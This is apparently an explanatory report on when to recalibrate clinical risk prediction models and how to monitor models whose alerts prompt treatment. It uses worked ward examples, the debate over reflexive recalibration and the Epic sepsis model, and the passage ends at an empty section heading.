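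A severity score can help ward staff decide whom to see first, but it is not a probability. It therefore has no observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio, and a doctor cannot compare it with a 10% treatment threshold. To turn the score into a risk, developers have to fit it to recorded events, which still requires a rule for labelling treated patients.

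## Deciding whether to recalibrate

Recalibration fits a model's predictions to recorded events, which, like training labels, can reflect the effects of treatment. Even if developers kept a drug's effect out of the training data, a hospital can bring it into the predictions by recalibrating on patients who took the drug. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the model overestimates risk and what the hospital uses the predictions for.

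### What recalibration does to a prediction

The two usual methods work on the log-odds of the predicted risk p, written logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) defines both. Intercept recalibration adds the same constant, a, for every patient:

logit(new risk) = a + logit(p)

This multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Logistic recalibration also multiplies the log-odds by a slope, b:

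logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(p)

A slope below 1 pulls high and low predictions closer together. The analyst estimates a and b with a logistic regression on the new patients' recorded outcomes.

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* shows how three ways of updating a model change its coefficients. The model predicts a couple's chance of having a baby over several cycles of IVF. Intercept recalibration moved the intercept from −0.995 to −0.983 and left the other coefficients unchanged. Logistic recalibration multiplied every coefficient by about 0.74, so the predictors kept their relative importance. Re-estimating the whole model changed their relative importance. For example, the coefficient for injecting sperm directly into the egg fell from 0.216 to almost zero.

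Logistic recalibration cannot worsen the fit in the data used to estimate it, because setting a to 0 and b to 1 gives back the original model. It also makes the new predictions add up to the number of recorded events, so O:E is exactly 1. The calibration intercept and slope, if recalculated in the same data, are 0 and 1 because a and b already include any adjustment that would have improved the fit. The AUC stays the same because the patients keep their order. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, a study of lung inflammation after radiotherapy, full recalibration gave an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, with no gain in discrimination. A good calibration plot after recalibration is therefore not evidence that the original model was wrong.

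### How recalibration can cause harm

Suppose a model correctly predicts an untreated risk of 24% for each of 1,000 patients. Clinicians give 750 of them a drug that halves the risk. The treated patients have 90 events and the other 250 have 60. That makes 150 events against 240 predicted, so O:E is 0.63. Recalibrating the intercept lowers every prediction to 15%.

The hospital's guideline recommends the drug at a risk of 20% or more. All 1,000 patients qualified before recalibration, and none do afterwards. If clinicians follow the new predictions and stop prescribing, the next 1,000 patients have 240 events, 90 more than before. The recalibrated model then underestimates risk, because it was accurate only while clinicians kept prescribing the drug.

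Statistical tests can't settle whether to recalibrate, because they don't show why a model overestimates risk. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a procedure that uses likelihood ratio tests to choose between keeping a model, changing its intercept, recalibrating it fully and refitting it. In the example, the test of the original model against one with a new intercept gives a statistic of about 49, far above the 3.84 needed to reject the original. The test correctly detects that fewer events happened than the model predicted, whatever the cause.

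Decision curve analysis, a common check on whether a model improves treatment decisions, also gives the wrong answer here. It calculates net benefit, which is the share of patients who would be treated under the model and have the event, minus a fraction of the share who would be treated and do not have it. The fraction is the odds at the treatment threshold, or 0.25 for a threshold of 20%. Based on recorded events, the original model has a net benefit of 0.15 − 0.25 × 0.85 = −0.06, and the recalibrated model, under which nobody is treated, has a net benefit of 0. Based on what would have happened without the drug, the original model's net benefit is 0.24 − 0.25 × 0.76 = 0.05. Recalibration would therefore wrongly appear to make the model more useful in a study that used recorded events.

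When clinicians treat mainly high-risk patients, the better-fitting method can do more harm. In the earlier cohort with untreated risks of 10% and 30%, clinicians treated the higher-risk half, and 138 events occurred instead of 200.

| | Untreated risk | Observed | After intercept recalibration | After logistic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk half | 10% | 10% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Higher-risk half | 30% | 17.6% | 21.1% | 17.6% |

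Logistic recalibration matches the observed rates perfectly, but it lowers the higher-risk patients' predictions below a 20% threshold. Intercept recalibration fits worse but keeps those predictions just above the threshold. It also lowers the predictions for the lower-risk half, none of whom took the drug.

The same thing can happen between subgroups if clinicians treat some more than others. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) distinguishes the resulting treatment-induced bias from true miscalibration. A hospital that recalibrated each subgroup separately would lower its predictions most for the patients it had treated best.

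Analysts can still recalibrate a model of untreated risk if they first correct the event count for treatment. Suppose the 1,000 patients had 135 events, 81 of them in the treated group. Adding back the events that the drug prevented gives 162 + 54 = 216, an O:E of 0.90. The model does overestimate, and its average prediction should fall from 24% to 21.6%. Recalibrating to the recorded events would have lowered it to 13.5%. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* similarly updated a model of prostate cancer's spread, using 709 men, to a scenario in which nobody had surgery. The update moved 11.6% of the men into a different risk band, 7.1% upwards and 4.5% downwards.

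### The case against automatic recalibration

In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to mathematically adjusting a miscalibrated model without considering why it is miscalibrated. They say this reflexive recalibration solves a publishing problem, because a model that looked bad now looks good. Their examples include three studies in which researchers recalibrated the Framingham heart disease model for new populations without discussing why it had failed there.

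Their main argument is a thought experiment. Hospital A develops Model X, which predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it to make Model X*. The cause is that pathologists at the two hospitals examine tumours differently. Which model doctors should use depends on facts that the calibration plot doesn't contain:

| Situation | Better choice |
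|---|---|
| A's pathology is typical and B is an outlier | X in most places |
| B's pathology is typical and A is an outlier | X* in most places |
| Both approaches are common | X or X*, depending on the hospital's approach |
| Three approaches are common | X, X* or a third model, depending on the approach |
| A's pathology is typical and B is about to adopt it | X, even at B |

Swaminathan and colleagues expect adopting X* to cause harm in the first and last cases and suboptimal results in the third and fourth. The first case is a weaker argument against local recalibration, because X* is still the right model for Hospital B and does harm only if other hospitals adopt it. The last case is a stronger one, because X* will soon be wrong even in Hospital B. Later treatment causes a more extreme version of this problem. Hospital B's pathologists would have changed their methods even without the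 recalibration, whereas in the example of 1,000 patients clinicians stop prescribing because of it.

They also doubt that "local" has a clear meaning. Patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris, so it is unclear whether a region, a city or a hospital should have its own version. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. Van Calster and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a precise calibration curve needs at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it, and a unit that small might take years to collect data on that many.

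Identifying why a model overestimates risk can help hospitals beyond the one where it was tested. A model of delirium in intensive care overestimated risk in an international study, and differences in sedation and admission policies could explain it. Any unit can check its own sedation policy without running a validation study. A model of seven-year cardiometabolic risk also overestimated risk in an Australian cohort. The model was based on data from 1989 to 2005, while the cohort ran from 2004 to 2012, when more people took statins and blood-pressure drugs. The two studies also defined cardiovascular disease differently. Recalibration would have corrected for both the change in treatment and the difference in definition, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin would want to correct only for the definition.

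The evidence for these causes is weaker than the argument needs, though, and asking for a cause doesn't help much if researchers accept the first one that sounds reasonable. Many of the explanations that Swaminathan and colleagues collect are the original researchers' suggestions of what "may" or "could" account for the gap. One attributes the Pooled Cohort Equations' overestimation to changes in salt and trans fat intake, although the same gap has several other plausible causes.

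### The case for updating

An inaccurate model also harms patients while researchers look for the reason. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) compared two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients. The NICE Framingham model had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2 (0.776 against 0.771) but overestimated risk. At a threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2. Statins may account for some of the overestimate by preventing events, but work by Pate's group on English records suggests that they explain little of such gaps.

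The paper concludes that when a model is poorly calibrated in a new setting, researchers should consider updating it, starting with the intercept and refitting fully if the sample is large enough. Its main example is a model that diagnoses blocked coronary arteries in patients with chest pain. In 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the model had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, and re-estimating its coefficients improved calibration. The objection about treatment doesn't apply here because the blockage is already there at diagnosis, so no later drug could have prevented it.

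Recalibration can help a lot when treatment is an unlikely cause of the overestimation. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* tested an American model of new high blood pressure on a Norwegian cohort. The model overestimated risk, and its net benefit was negative for higher predictions, so using it there was worse than treating nobody. A simple recalibration brought it close to the best model the researchers had built from the Norwegian data. Few people take drugs to prevent high blood pressure before they have it, so updating was probably right. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* gives an even clearer case, a model of coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease. Its developers had deliberately overrepresented children with aneurysms in the training data, so it predicted about 18 times as many aneurysms as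 occurred (O:E 0.054). Intercept recalibration brought O:E to 1.00 and left the slope at 0.94.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, arguing that a good result on one or a few outside datasets is weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next hospital, particularly if its inputs reflect how a hospital delivers care. They propose that each hospital test the model on its own past records, then record its predictions without acting on them, and fine-tune it on the data from that period. The hospital would repeat the validation after the model goes live. They note that Epic moved in this direction after criticism of its sepsis model.

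During a silent period, the model doesn't prompt treatment, but ordinary care continues. If doctors already give the drug to 75% of patients, the silent data contain 150 events, and fine-tuning on them lowers the prediction to 15%, as recalibration did. Silent testing is a good way to measure the risk under current care, but a hospital that wants the untreated risk still has to correct the silent data for treatment.

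More recent reviews still recommend updating, often because treatment has improved. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, a 2026 review of models for people with type 2 diabetes, says periodic updating and local recalibration "should be the rule, not the exception", partly because of wider use of statins and newer diabetes drugs. *Performance, Recalibration, and Implementation of In-Hospital Mortality Prediction Models for Myocardial Infarction* makes a similar case for heart attacks, because modern procedures and drugs make older models overestimate deaths. Updating for this reason is sensible when predicting deaths among patients who will all get modern care, but it would be a mistake for a model that helps decide who gets a statin.

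Updating too often has its own drawbacks. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that routine updating could add variability, and they recommend the simplest update that deals with the error. However, *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) found that any regular updating was better than leaving a model alone, and that recalibration did at least as well as refitting while needing less data. Both studies judge a model by recorded outcomes, so neither could detect the kind of harm in the example.

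### When nobody knows the cause

The two sides overlap more than their papers' titles suggest. Andrew Vickers, who co-wrote *Against reflexive recalibration*, belongs to the group that Van Calster and colleagues represented in their 2019 paper, and Nigam Shah co-wrote both *Against reflexive recalibration* and the call for local validation. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once researchers have looked into the cause. Van Calster and colleagues accept in their 2023 paper that a model can invalidate its own predictions by prompting effective treatment, but they still recommend updating a model when its calibration is poor. The two sides disagree about whether to find an explanation before changing the model or to update it as soon as its predictions are clearly off.

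Swaminathan and colleagues admit that finding the cause of miscalibration takes expertise and data that a hospital may not have. They argue that even partial understanding helps, but they give no rule for a hospital that doesn't understand the cause at all.

Van Amsterdam, who cites Swaminathan and colleagues, bases a rule on his distinction between diagnosis and prognosis. If the predictors include consequences of the disease, such as symptoms, he thinks the model probably needs to be recalibrated in every new setting. If the predictors are causes of a future event, he thinks a marked change in calibration should be investigated. Nearly all the models that later treatment affects predict future events, so for those models he agrees with Swaminathan and colleagues.

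In *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) argue for the opposite default, that anyone who uses a risk equation where the event rate differs should first adjust the equation for the difference. They show that adjusting the intercept is the same as applying Bayes' rule with the new event rate. The adjustment is correct if the predictors are distributed as before among people who have the event and among people who don't, but they doubt that this condition often holds exactly. In their numerical example, the event rate rises from 47% to 62%. For people without the marker, the adjustment raises the predicted risk from 37.5% to 52.8%, close to the true 53.3%. For people with it, the prediction goes from 75% to 84.8%, past the true 80%, so the error barely shrinks. In their simulations, the adjustment sometimes made predictions worse. Targeted treatment violates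 the condition for a correct adjustment because it prevents events mainly in patients with high-risk predictors.

A hospital that can't find the cause of the overestimate can still compare the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Suppose the drug in the first example is sold without a prescription, so the records don't show who took it. The 150 events could then mean either that 750 patients took the drug and the untreated risk is 24%, or that nobody took it and the untreated risk is 15%. The drug halves the risk, so at the 20% threshold ten courses prevent one event. A hospital that chose this threshold deliberately considers that worthwhile.

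If the true risk is 24% and the hospital recalibrates, it treats nobody. It fails to prevent 120 events and avoids 1,000 courses of treatment, which it values as equal to 100 events, for a net loss of 20 events. If the true risk is 15% and the hospital leaves the model alone, it treats everyone. It prevents 75 events but uses 1,000 courses, for a net loss of 25 events. The two losses are similar, so neither always recalibrating nor never recalibrating is a safe default. On these figures, the hospital should leave the model alone if it thinks there is more than about a 56% chance that treatment explains the apparent overestimate. Asking a hundred patients whether they take the drug would probably show whether it does.

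The cause often makes no difference to the decision. With a threshold of 10%, the hospital would treat these patients whether their risk was 15% or 24%. Checking this first could avoid a long investigation.

### Matching the action to the cause and the use

The next table applies when the model was built to predict untreated risk and the tests described for the Pooled Cohort Equations have identified the main cause of a low O:E.

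| Cause of the gap | Deciding on that treatment | Counselling | Planning capacity | Comparing hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later treatment | Leave the model alone | Show risk with and without treatment | Recalibrate a separate copy | Recalibrate once, on all hospitals together |
| Case mix (patients differ in something the model omits) | Rebuild with the missing factor, or recalibrate if it isn't recorded | Same | Recalibrate | Rebuild with the missing factor |
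| Outcome recording | Leave the model alone and correct the records | Same | Recalibrate only if the local definition matches the workload | Withdraw until all hospitals record the outcome alike |
| Faulty or outdated model | Recalibrate if the ranking is sound, otherwise withdraw and rebuild | Same | Recalibrate | Rebuild |

The top left cell applies only if the number of events, corrected for treatment, matches the number the model predicted. If the two still differ, the hospital should recalibrate to the corrected events, as in the example with 216. A model whose developers ignored treatment in their own data may already underestimate untreated risk. If it underestimates as badly as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma, the hospital should stop using it for treatment decisions until someone rebuilds it.

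For counselling, the recalibrated 15% is correct only for a patient who doesn't yet know whether they will get the drug. The risk is 24% without the drug and 12% with it. A patient deciding whether to take it needs both numbers, which can come from a model that estimates risk under each option, like those in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*.

A manager planning beds for the next 1,000 patients needs to know that about 150 will have the event, so recalibration is right if clinicians keep treating patients as they do now. Someone might later misuse the same figures at the bedside. Keeping the recalibrated model as a separate copy, labelled as risk under current care, makes this less likely. If predictions exceed recorded events because the records miss real ones, recalibrating would leave the hospital with too few beds.

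Comparing hospitals requires applying the same model to all of them. If each hospital recalibrates the model to its own patients, every hospital's O:E becomes 1 and the ratios no longer show which hospitals have better outcomes. An outdated model is also misleading. By 2011, EuroSCORE predicted that 7.6% of heart surgery patients in Great Britain and Ireland would die, but 2.8% did. A hospital with similar patients and a 4% death rate would have had an O:E of 0.53 and looked excellent, although its death rate was 43% above average. Recalibrating the model once, on all hospitals together, would have given it an O:E of 1.43. Analysts shouldn't correct the deaths for treatment here, because the comparison is partly meant to show which hospitals treat patients better.

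When case mix differs, the model usually needs to change only if the new patients differ in something it omits, as with South Asian patients and the Pooled Cohort Equations. In that case, adding the omitted factor is better than shifting everyone's predicted risk.

Whether to recalibrate or rebuild a faulty model depends on the type of error. The Kawasaki model got everyone's odds wrong by the same factor, so changing the intercept was enough. Swaminathan and colleagues describe two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers had refitted the intercept. The models came from a younger cohort, and the links between dementia and predictors such as weight and cholesterol change with age. A hospital with older patients would need to re-estimate those links before using either model to decide on treatment.

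## Monitoring a model whose predictions prompt treatment

A hospital has to keep checking a model's performance whether or not it recalibrates the model. This gets harder once the model is in use, because its predictions prompt treatment that changes the outcomes the hospital uses to judge it.

### From alert to apparent false alarm

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a ward each month, and a model predicts who will go into shock. It flags 200 patients as having an untreated risk of 40% and gives the other 800 a risk of 5%, so it predicts 120 cases of shock. Both risks are correct, and 120 cases occur in the first month, when the hospital hides the predictions. The hospital then shows the alerts to clinicians, who give 150 of the flagged patients an early treatment that halves their risk.

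| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 200 flagged patients | 80 | 50 |
| Events among the other 800 | 40 | 40 |
| O:E | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Flagged patients who had the event | 40% | 25% |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The treatment prevented 30 events. In the records, those 30 patients look the same as the 120 flagged patients who would have stayed well anyway, so a reviewer counts 150 false alarms. Balcarcel and colleagues call this a negative feedback loop and describe the same steps for low blood pressure in sepsis. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) demonstrated this with a published hospital model by altering patients' records as if clinicians had treated more of the flagged patients and prevented some of their events. The AUC dropped significantly as treatment became more common and more effective, although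 the predictions did not change.

Retraining can instead raise the predicted risk when clinicians withhold a treatment from patients with a poor outlook. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, the heart-lung machine, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model, built on records from 2015 to 2020, predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, such patients don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on those years, the predicted chance of survival falls to 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital has no records that could reveal it.

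An analyst who checked this model before the retraining would find little wrong. It predicted 91 deaths for every 100 such patients and all 100 died, an O:E of 1.10. Recalibrating would raise their predicted risk of death and exclude them more firmly from treatment. Doctors do ration treatment in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

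### Why stable calibration can be a bad sign

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed any treatment that affects the outcome. For patients with a given predictor value, calibration before deployment means that the prediction equals their event rate under the old treatment policy, and calibration afterwards means that the same prediction equals their event rate under the new policy. The two event rates must therefore be equal, so either these patients' treatment did not change or the treatment makes no difference to their event rate. On the invented ward, the flagged patients' event rate could stay at 40% only if clinicians ignored the alerts or the treatment had no effect.

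The theorem concerns calibration at each level of the predictor, so an overall O:E of 1.00 doesn't show that a model has had no effect. The ward's O:E could return to 1.00 if alerts prevented 30 events in a month when sicker patients had 30 more. The theorem also doesn't apply to models that don't prompt treatment, such as one that helps managers plan beds, which should stay calibrated.

When a model improves care, its AUC can rise or fall. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what each change means in the simple case covered by the table, where clinicians treat everyone whose predicted chance of the event is above a threshold.

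| The model predicts | Before the model, clinicians treated | If the AUC rises, deployment was | If the AUC falls, deployment was |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad event, such as a heart attack | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A bad event | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A good event, such as survival | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A good event | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

In every row, the model changes treatment for only one of two groups, so a change in the AUC shows whether that group's outcomes moved towards or away from the other's. The researchers' example for the bottom row is palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone now reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, because they are more likely to survive six months. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose 60% of the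 slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survived six months with treatment, and survival in the fast-growing group drops to 25% without it. If the groups are the same size, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would call the deployment a success, although 15 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours now die within six months.

The team also ran numerical experiments with a range of treatment effects. Some harmful deployments raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped on average and its effects were not extreme.

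The table assumes that the model has one yes-or-no predictor, that this predictor is equally common before and after deployment, and that clinicians previously treated either everybody or nobody. Most wards don't meet the last condition. Suppose 200 high-risk patients have an untreated risk of 40%, 800 low-risk patients have an untreated risk of 10%, and clinicians used to give half of each group a treatment that halves the risk. After the model arrives, they treat three-quarters of the high-risk group and, reassured by the low scores, nobody else. Events rise from 120 to 130. The AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.61, which would count as a benefit under one row of the table and a harm under another. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging, after the fact, a model that a hospital deployed without a proper evaluation.

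### Telling success from failure

O:E can also fall after deployment because the model no longer fits the ward's patients. Suppose the clinicians on the first ward ignore the alerts, and the hospital opens a new unit that takes the sickest patients, selecting them on signs that the model doesn't include. The 200 flagged patients who remain on the ward then have a true risk of 25%, not 40%. They have 50 events and the other 800 patients have 40, so every figure in the ward's "alerts shown" column is the same as before. Switching off the model would cause 30 more events a month in the original example but none in this one, where the model needs repair.

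A hospital can tell the two cases apart from its treatment records, because clinicians treated 150 flagged patients in one case and none in the other. Hospitals should therefore track treatment and outcomes alongside calibration.

| Treatment of flagged patients | Events among flagged patients | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Fall by about as much as trials predict | The alerts are preventing events |
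| Rises | Stay the same | The treatment comes too late, doesn't work, or is part of the outcome's definition |
| Stays the same | Fall | Different patients, better care of other kinds, or missed events |
| Falls | Rise | Clinicians are withholding a treatment that works |

The size of the fall in O:E matters as well as its direction. Treating 150 patients with a 40% risk should prevent 30 events if the treatment halves the risk. If O:E had fallen to 0.55 instead of 0.75, the ward would have had 54 fewer events than predicted, and 24 of them would need another explanation.

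Comparing outcomes before and after deployment also has weaknesses. Ansari and colleagues point out that outcomes may improve because of the season or a change in practice unrelated to the model. An accurate model may fail to improve outcomes because clinicians don't trust it or have no effective treatment to offer.

### How much treatment could explain Epic's poor results

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a good test because many American hospitals used it to prompt treatment and outside researchers found it much less accurate than Epic had reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 7% of the stays. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, reports about 109 alerts for each true case.

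Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest re-examining results like these, since successful treatment lowers the AUC. Data from the later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues give a rough upper limit on this effect. The model flagged 38% of the 3,766 sepsis cases (about 1,430) before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 8% of its flags were correct, which implies about 17,900 flagged stays. Suppose, very generously, that clinicians treated every flagged patient because of the alert and halved their risk of sepsis. Without the alerts, there would have been about 2,860 cases among the flagged patients, and 16% of the flags would have been correct. The AUC calculated only from who was flagged would have been 0.67 instead of 0.58. Adding the same 0.09 to the 2021 result gives about 0.72. Treatment could therefore hide moderately good performance but not excellent performance, and only if the alerts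 were far more effective than anyone has shown.

The second version of the model provides more evidence against treatment as the main cause. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the new version issued alerts while the old one ran silently. The new version was more accurate at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. If prompted treatment were the main reason for poor accuracy, the new version should have been less accurate, because clinicians were acting on its alerts. The comparison is imperfect because the new version is a different model that each hospital had tuned to its own records, and because its alerts may have added to the sepsis labels, which depend partly on antibiotics. Sepsis rates at all four sites also stayed close to their historical levels, so there is no sign that the new alerts prevented many cases.

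Other explanations are more plausible. One of the 2021 researchers, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the start of sepsis differently, using billing codes. Hospitals also differ. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of why the model's accuracy varied across nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. Alerts to clinicians can't account for most of a range that wide, especially as the tests also differed in when they stopped counting predictions.

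### Whether patients do better

A sepsis alert is worth having if it helps patients, whatever its AUC. Epic made this argument after Kamran and colleagues published their results. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations using the same model with different workflows had published findings of positive effects on patients.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), another American sepsis alert, has better-documented benefits. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which TREWS reduced organ failure and in-hospital deaths, and clinicians ordered antibiotics more often and sooner. *Transforming sepsis management* lists an AUC of 0.97 in the developers' own testing and 0.88 in prospective use at five hospitals with about 590,000 patients. Prevented cases may account for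 some of the drop, but models usually do worse on new patients anyway, and these causes can't be separated using the two AUCs alone.

Evidence for most other systems is limited. The 2025 review concludes that the clinical impact of AI early warning for sepsis is still largely uncertain. The 2026 study of Epic's second version was not designed to measure its effect on mortality. The steady sepsis rates in that study don't show whether the alerts helped, because alerts could have prevented some cases while prompting enough cultures and antibiotics to add a similar number of new sepsis labels.

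### Running the model silently

*Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis after surgery, says a silent period before launch can show whether the data arrive on time, how many alerts staff would receive and how well the model predicts. The silent period delays the launch, and patients don't benefit from the alerts in the meantime.

A silent period can't show how clinicians will respond, and it is hard to repeat once the model is live. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care, so only the old version ran silently. Its predictions prompted no treatment, but the patients it flagged could still be treated because of the new version's alerts.

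### Withholding some alerts

A hospital can keep collecting outcome data that the model hasn't influenced if it hides the model's output for a random selection of patients. On the invented ward, alerts change treatment only for flagged patients, so the hospital needs to hide only some of those alerts. If it hides 10% of them, 20 flagged patients a month get ordinary care. After six months, it can estimate the event rate among these 120 patients to within about 9 percentage points, which is enough to tell whether the true risk is 40%, as predicted, or 25%. Showing the alerts would have prevented 18 events among these patients.

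Ansari and colleagues describe randomly withholding some alerts as a perpetual or recurring randomised trial. They warn that this becomes harder to justify as clinicians rely more on the alerts, because a missing alert may then put a patient at risk. Withholding alerts is easier to justify at a hospital with no good evidence that they work.

The same patients can show whether the alerts change outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many patients such a test needs. If the event rates in the two groups add up to s and differ by d, the minimum number in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

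N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) ÷ (2d²)

With rates of 40% without the alert and 25% with it, N is 75. If the alert lowers the rate only to 36%, N is about 1,130. At these sizes, the expected result just reaches significance, so a study would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly twice as many patients.

Gower-Winter and Krempl's own, more drastic method assigns predictions at random before anyone has trained a model, then tests whether outcomes differ between the groups. On a ward, this would mean telling clinicians that some healthy patients are at high risk. Hiding some real alerts gives a similar comparison for the flagged patients without misleading anyone. Simply comparing outcomes between groups also assumes that predictions affect all kinds of patients equally, so it can miss an alert that helps some and harms others.

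### Randomising wards or hospitals

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best experiment. Researchers randomly assign clinicians, wards or hospitals to work with or without the model, then compare average outcomes. This avoids having one doctor see alerts for some patients and not others. It also shows whether using the model improves outcomes, which no measure of accuracy can do.

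A trial that randomises wards needs more patients than one that randomises individuals, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes and each one adds less information. If a ward contributes 500 patients and 1% of the variation in outcomes is between wards, the trial needs about six times as many. Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials can take several years, by which time the patients or the model may have changed. A hospital that plans to introduce a model ward by ward can make a trial less demanding by choosing the order at random, which gives it a comparison group during the rollout.

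### Correcting the accuracy figures

Ansari and colleagues estimate how accurate the model would look without its own influence. They first calculate how much the model has changed the overall event rate:

change due to the model = (effect of treatment × share treated after deployment) − (effect of treatment × share treated before)

They then divide this change by the share of patients flagged and subtract the result from the observed share of flagged patients who had the event. On the invented ward, treatment lowers a flagged patient's risk by 20 percentage points, and the share of all patients treated rises from 0 to 15%. The change due to the model is −0.20 × 0.15 = −0.03. Flagged patients make up 20% of the ward, and 25% of them had the event, so the method gives the correct share, 0.25 + 0.03/0.20 = 0.40.

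In simulations, the corrected figures were close to the true ones. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected share of flagged patients who had the event was about 65% too low in relative terms. The method needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, with no unmeasured confounding. It also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts, and it works only for models that make one prediction per patient. If clinicians already gave the treatment to some patients before deployment, the corrected figure describes outcomes under that earlier care, not the untreated risk.

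### Monitoring untreated patients

Feng and colleagues (2022) monitor only the patients who did not get the extra treatment. They use a cumulative sum chart, which adds up the differences between patients' outcomes and predictions from every possible starting point and keeps the largest total. While the model stays calibrated, positive and negative differences roughly cancel out. If patients' risk changes, the total grows as new patients are added until it crosses a limit and triggers an alarm. The researchers set the limit by simulation to keep the chance of a false alarm at 10% over the whole monitoring period.

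Untreated patients are usually a biased sample, but the procedure is still valid if treatment is unrelated to untreated risk among patients with the same prediction (and the same values of any other recorded factors the analyst includes), or if the bias stays constant. In the second case, suppose clinicians don't treat flagged patients who look well, and these patients' risk is 30% instead of 40%. The chart uses 30% as its baseline and responds only if that rate changes. It can detect a change without estimating anyone's chance of treatment, but it can't show whether the model was right to begin with.

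The main drawback is that changes in risk take longer to detect when clinicians follow the model closely. On the invented ward, 50 flagged patients a month go untreated. A single test needs about 80 untreated patients to detect a fall in their risk from 40% to 25%, which takes less than two months. If clinicians treated 95% of flagged patients, only 10 a month would go untreated and the same test would take about eight months. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. When risk changed mainly among high-risk patients, greater trust in the model substantially delayed the alarm. When risk changed equally at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference. In another simulation, clinicians changed how they chose patients just as the risk itself changed, and the chance of detecting the change in risk fell by 30%.

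They also applied the procedure to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The procedure raised an alarm for the fixed model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared six procedures on a simulated model of unplanned readmission within 30 days. Clinicians could book a follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one. The researchers combined three things to monitor with two sources of data, either ordinary records or a trial that randomised follow-up:

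| What to monitor | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of high-risk and low-risk predictions | Easy to interpret | Slow; with ordinary records, needs a period after launch to learn whom clinicians treat |
| The same, within chosen subgroups | Can catch a problem confined to one group | Needs more data at the start, and the right choice of subgroups |
| Whether predictions are too extreme in any subgroup | Fastest of the three; works without estimating who gets treated | Harder to interpret, and small errors can trigger it |

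The researchers also tested a naive procedure that ignored the effect of treatment. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when risk changed for everyone, partly because the apparent accuracy of high-risk predictions had already dropped when the model went live. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Randomising follow-up sped up detection only when the change affected patients who had a follow-up appointment, which clinicians booked less often in ordinary practice. For this model, the researchers thought the third option with ordinary records was reasonable, though it still assumes no unmeasured confounding.

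Ansari and colleagues object that both papers' procedures can detect a change but can't measure its size. A hospital that gets an alarm still has to work out what happened and how large the error is.

### How retraining can undo the benefit

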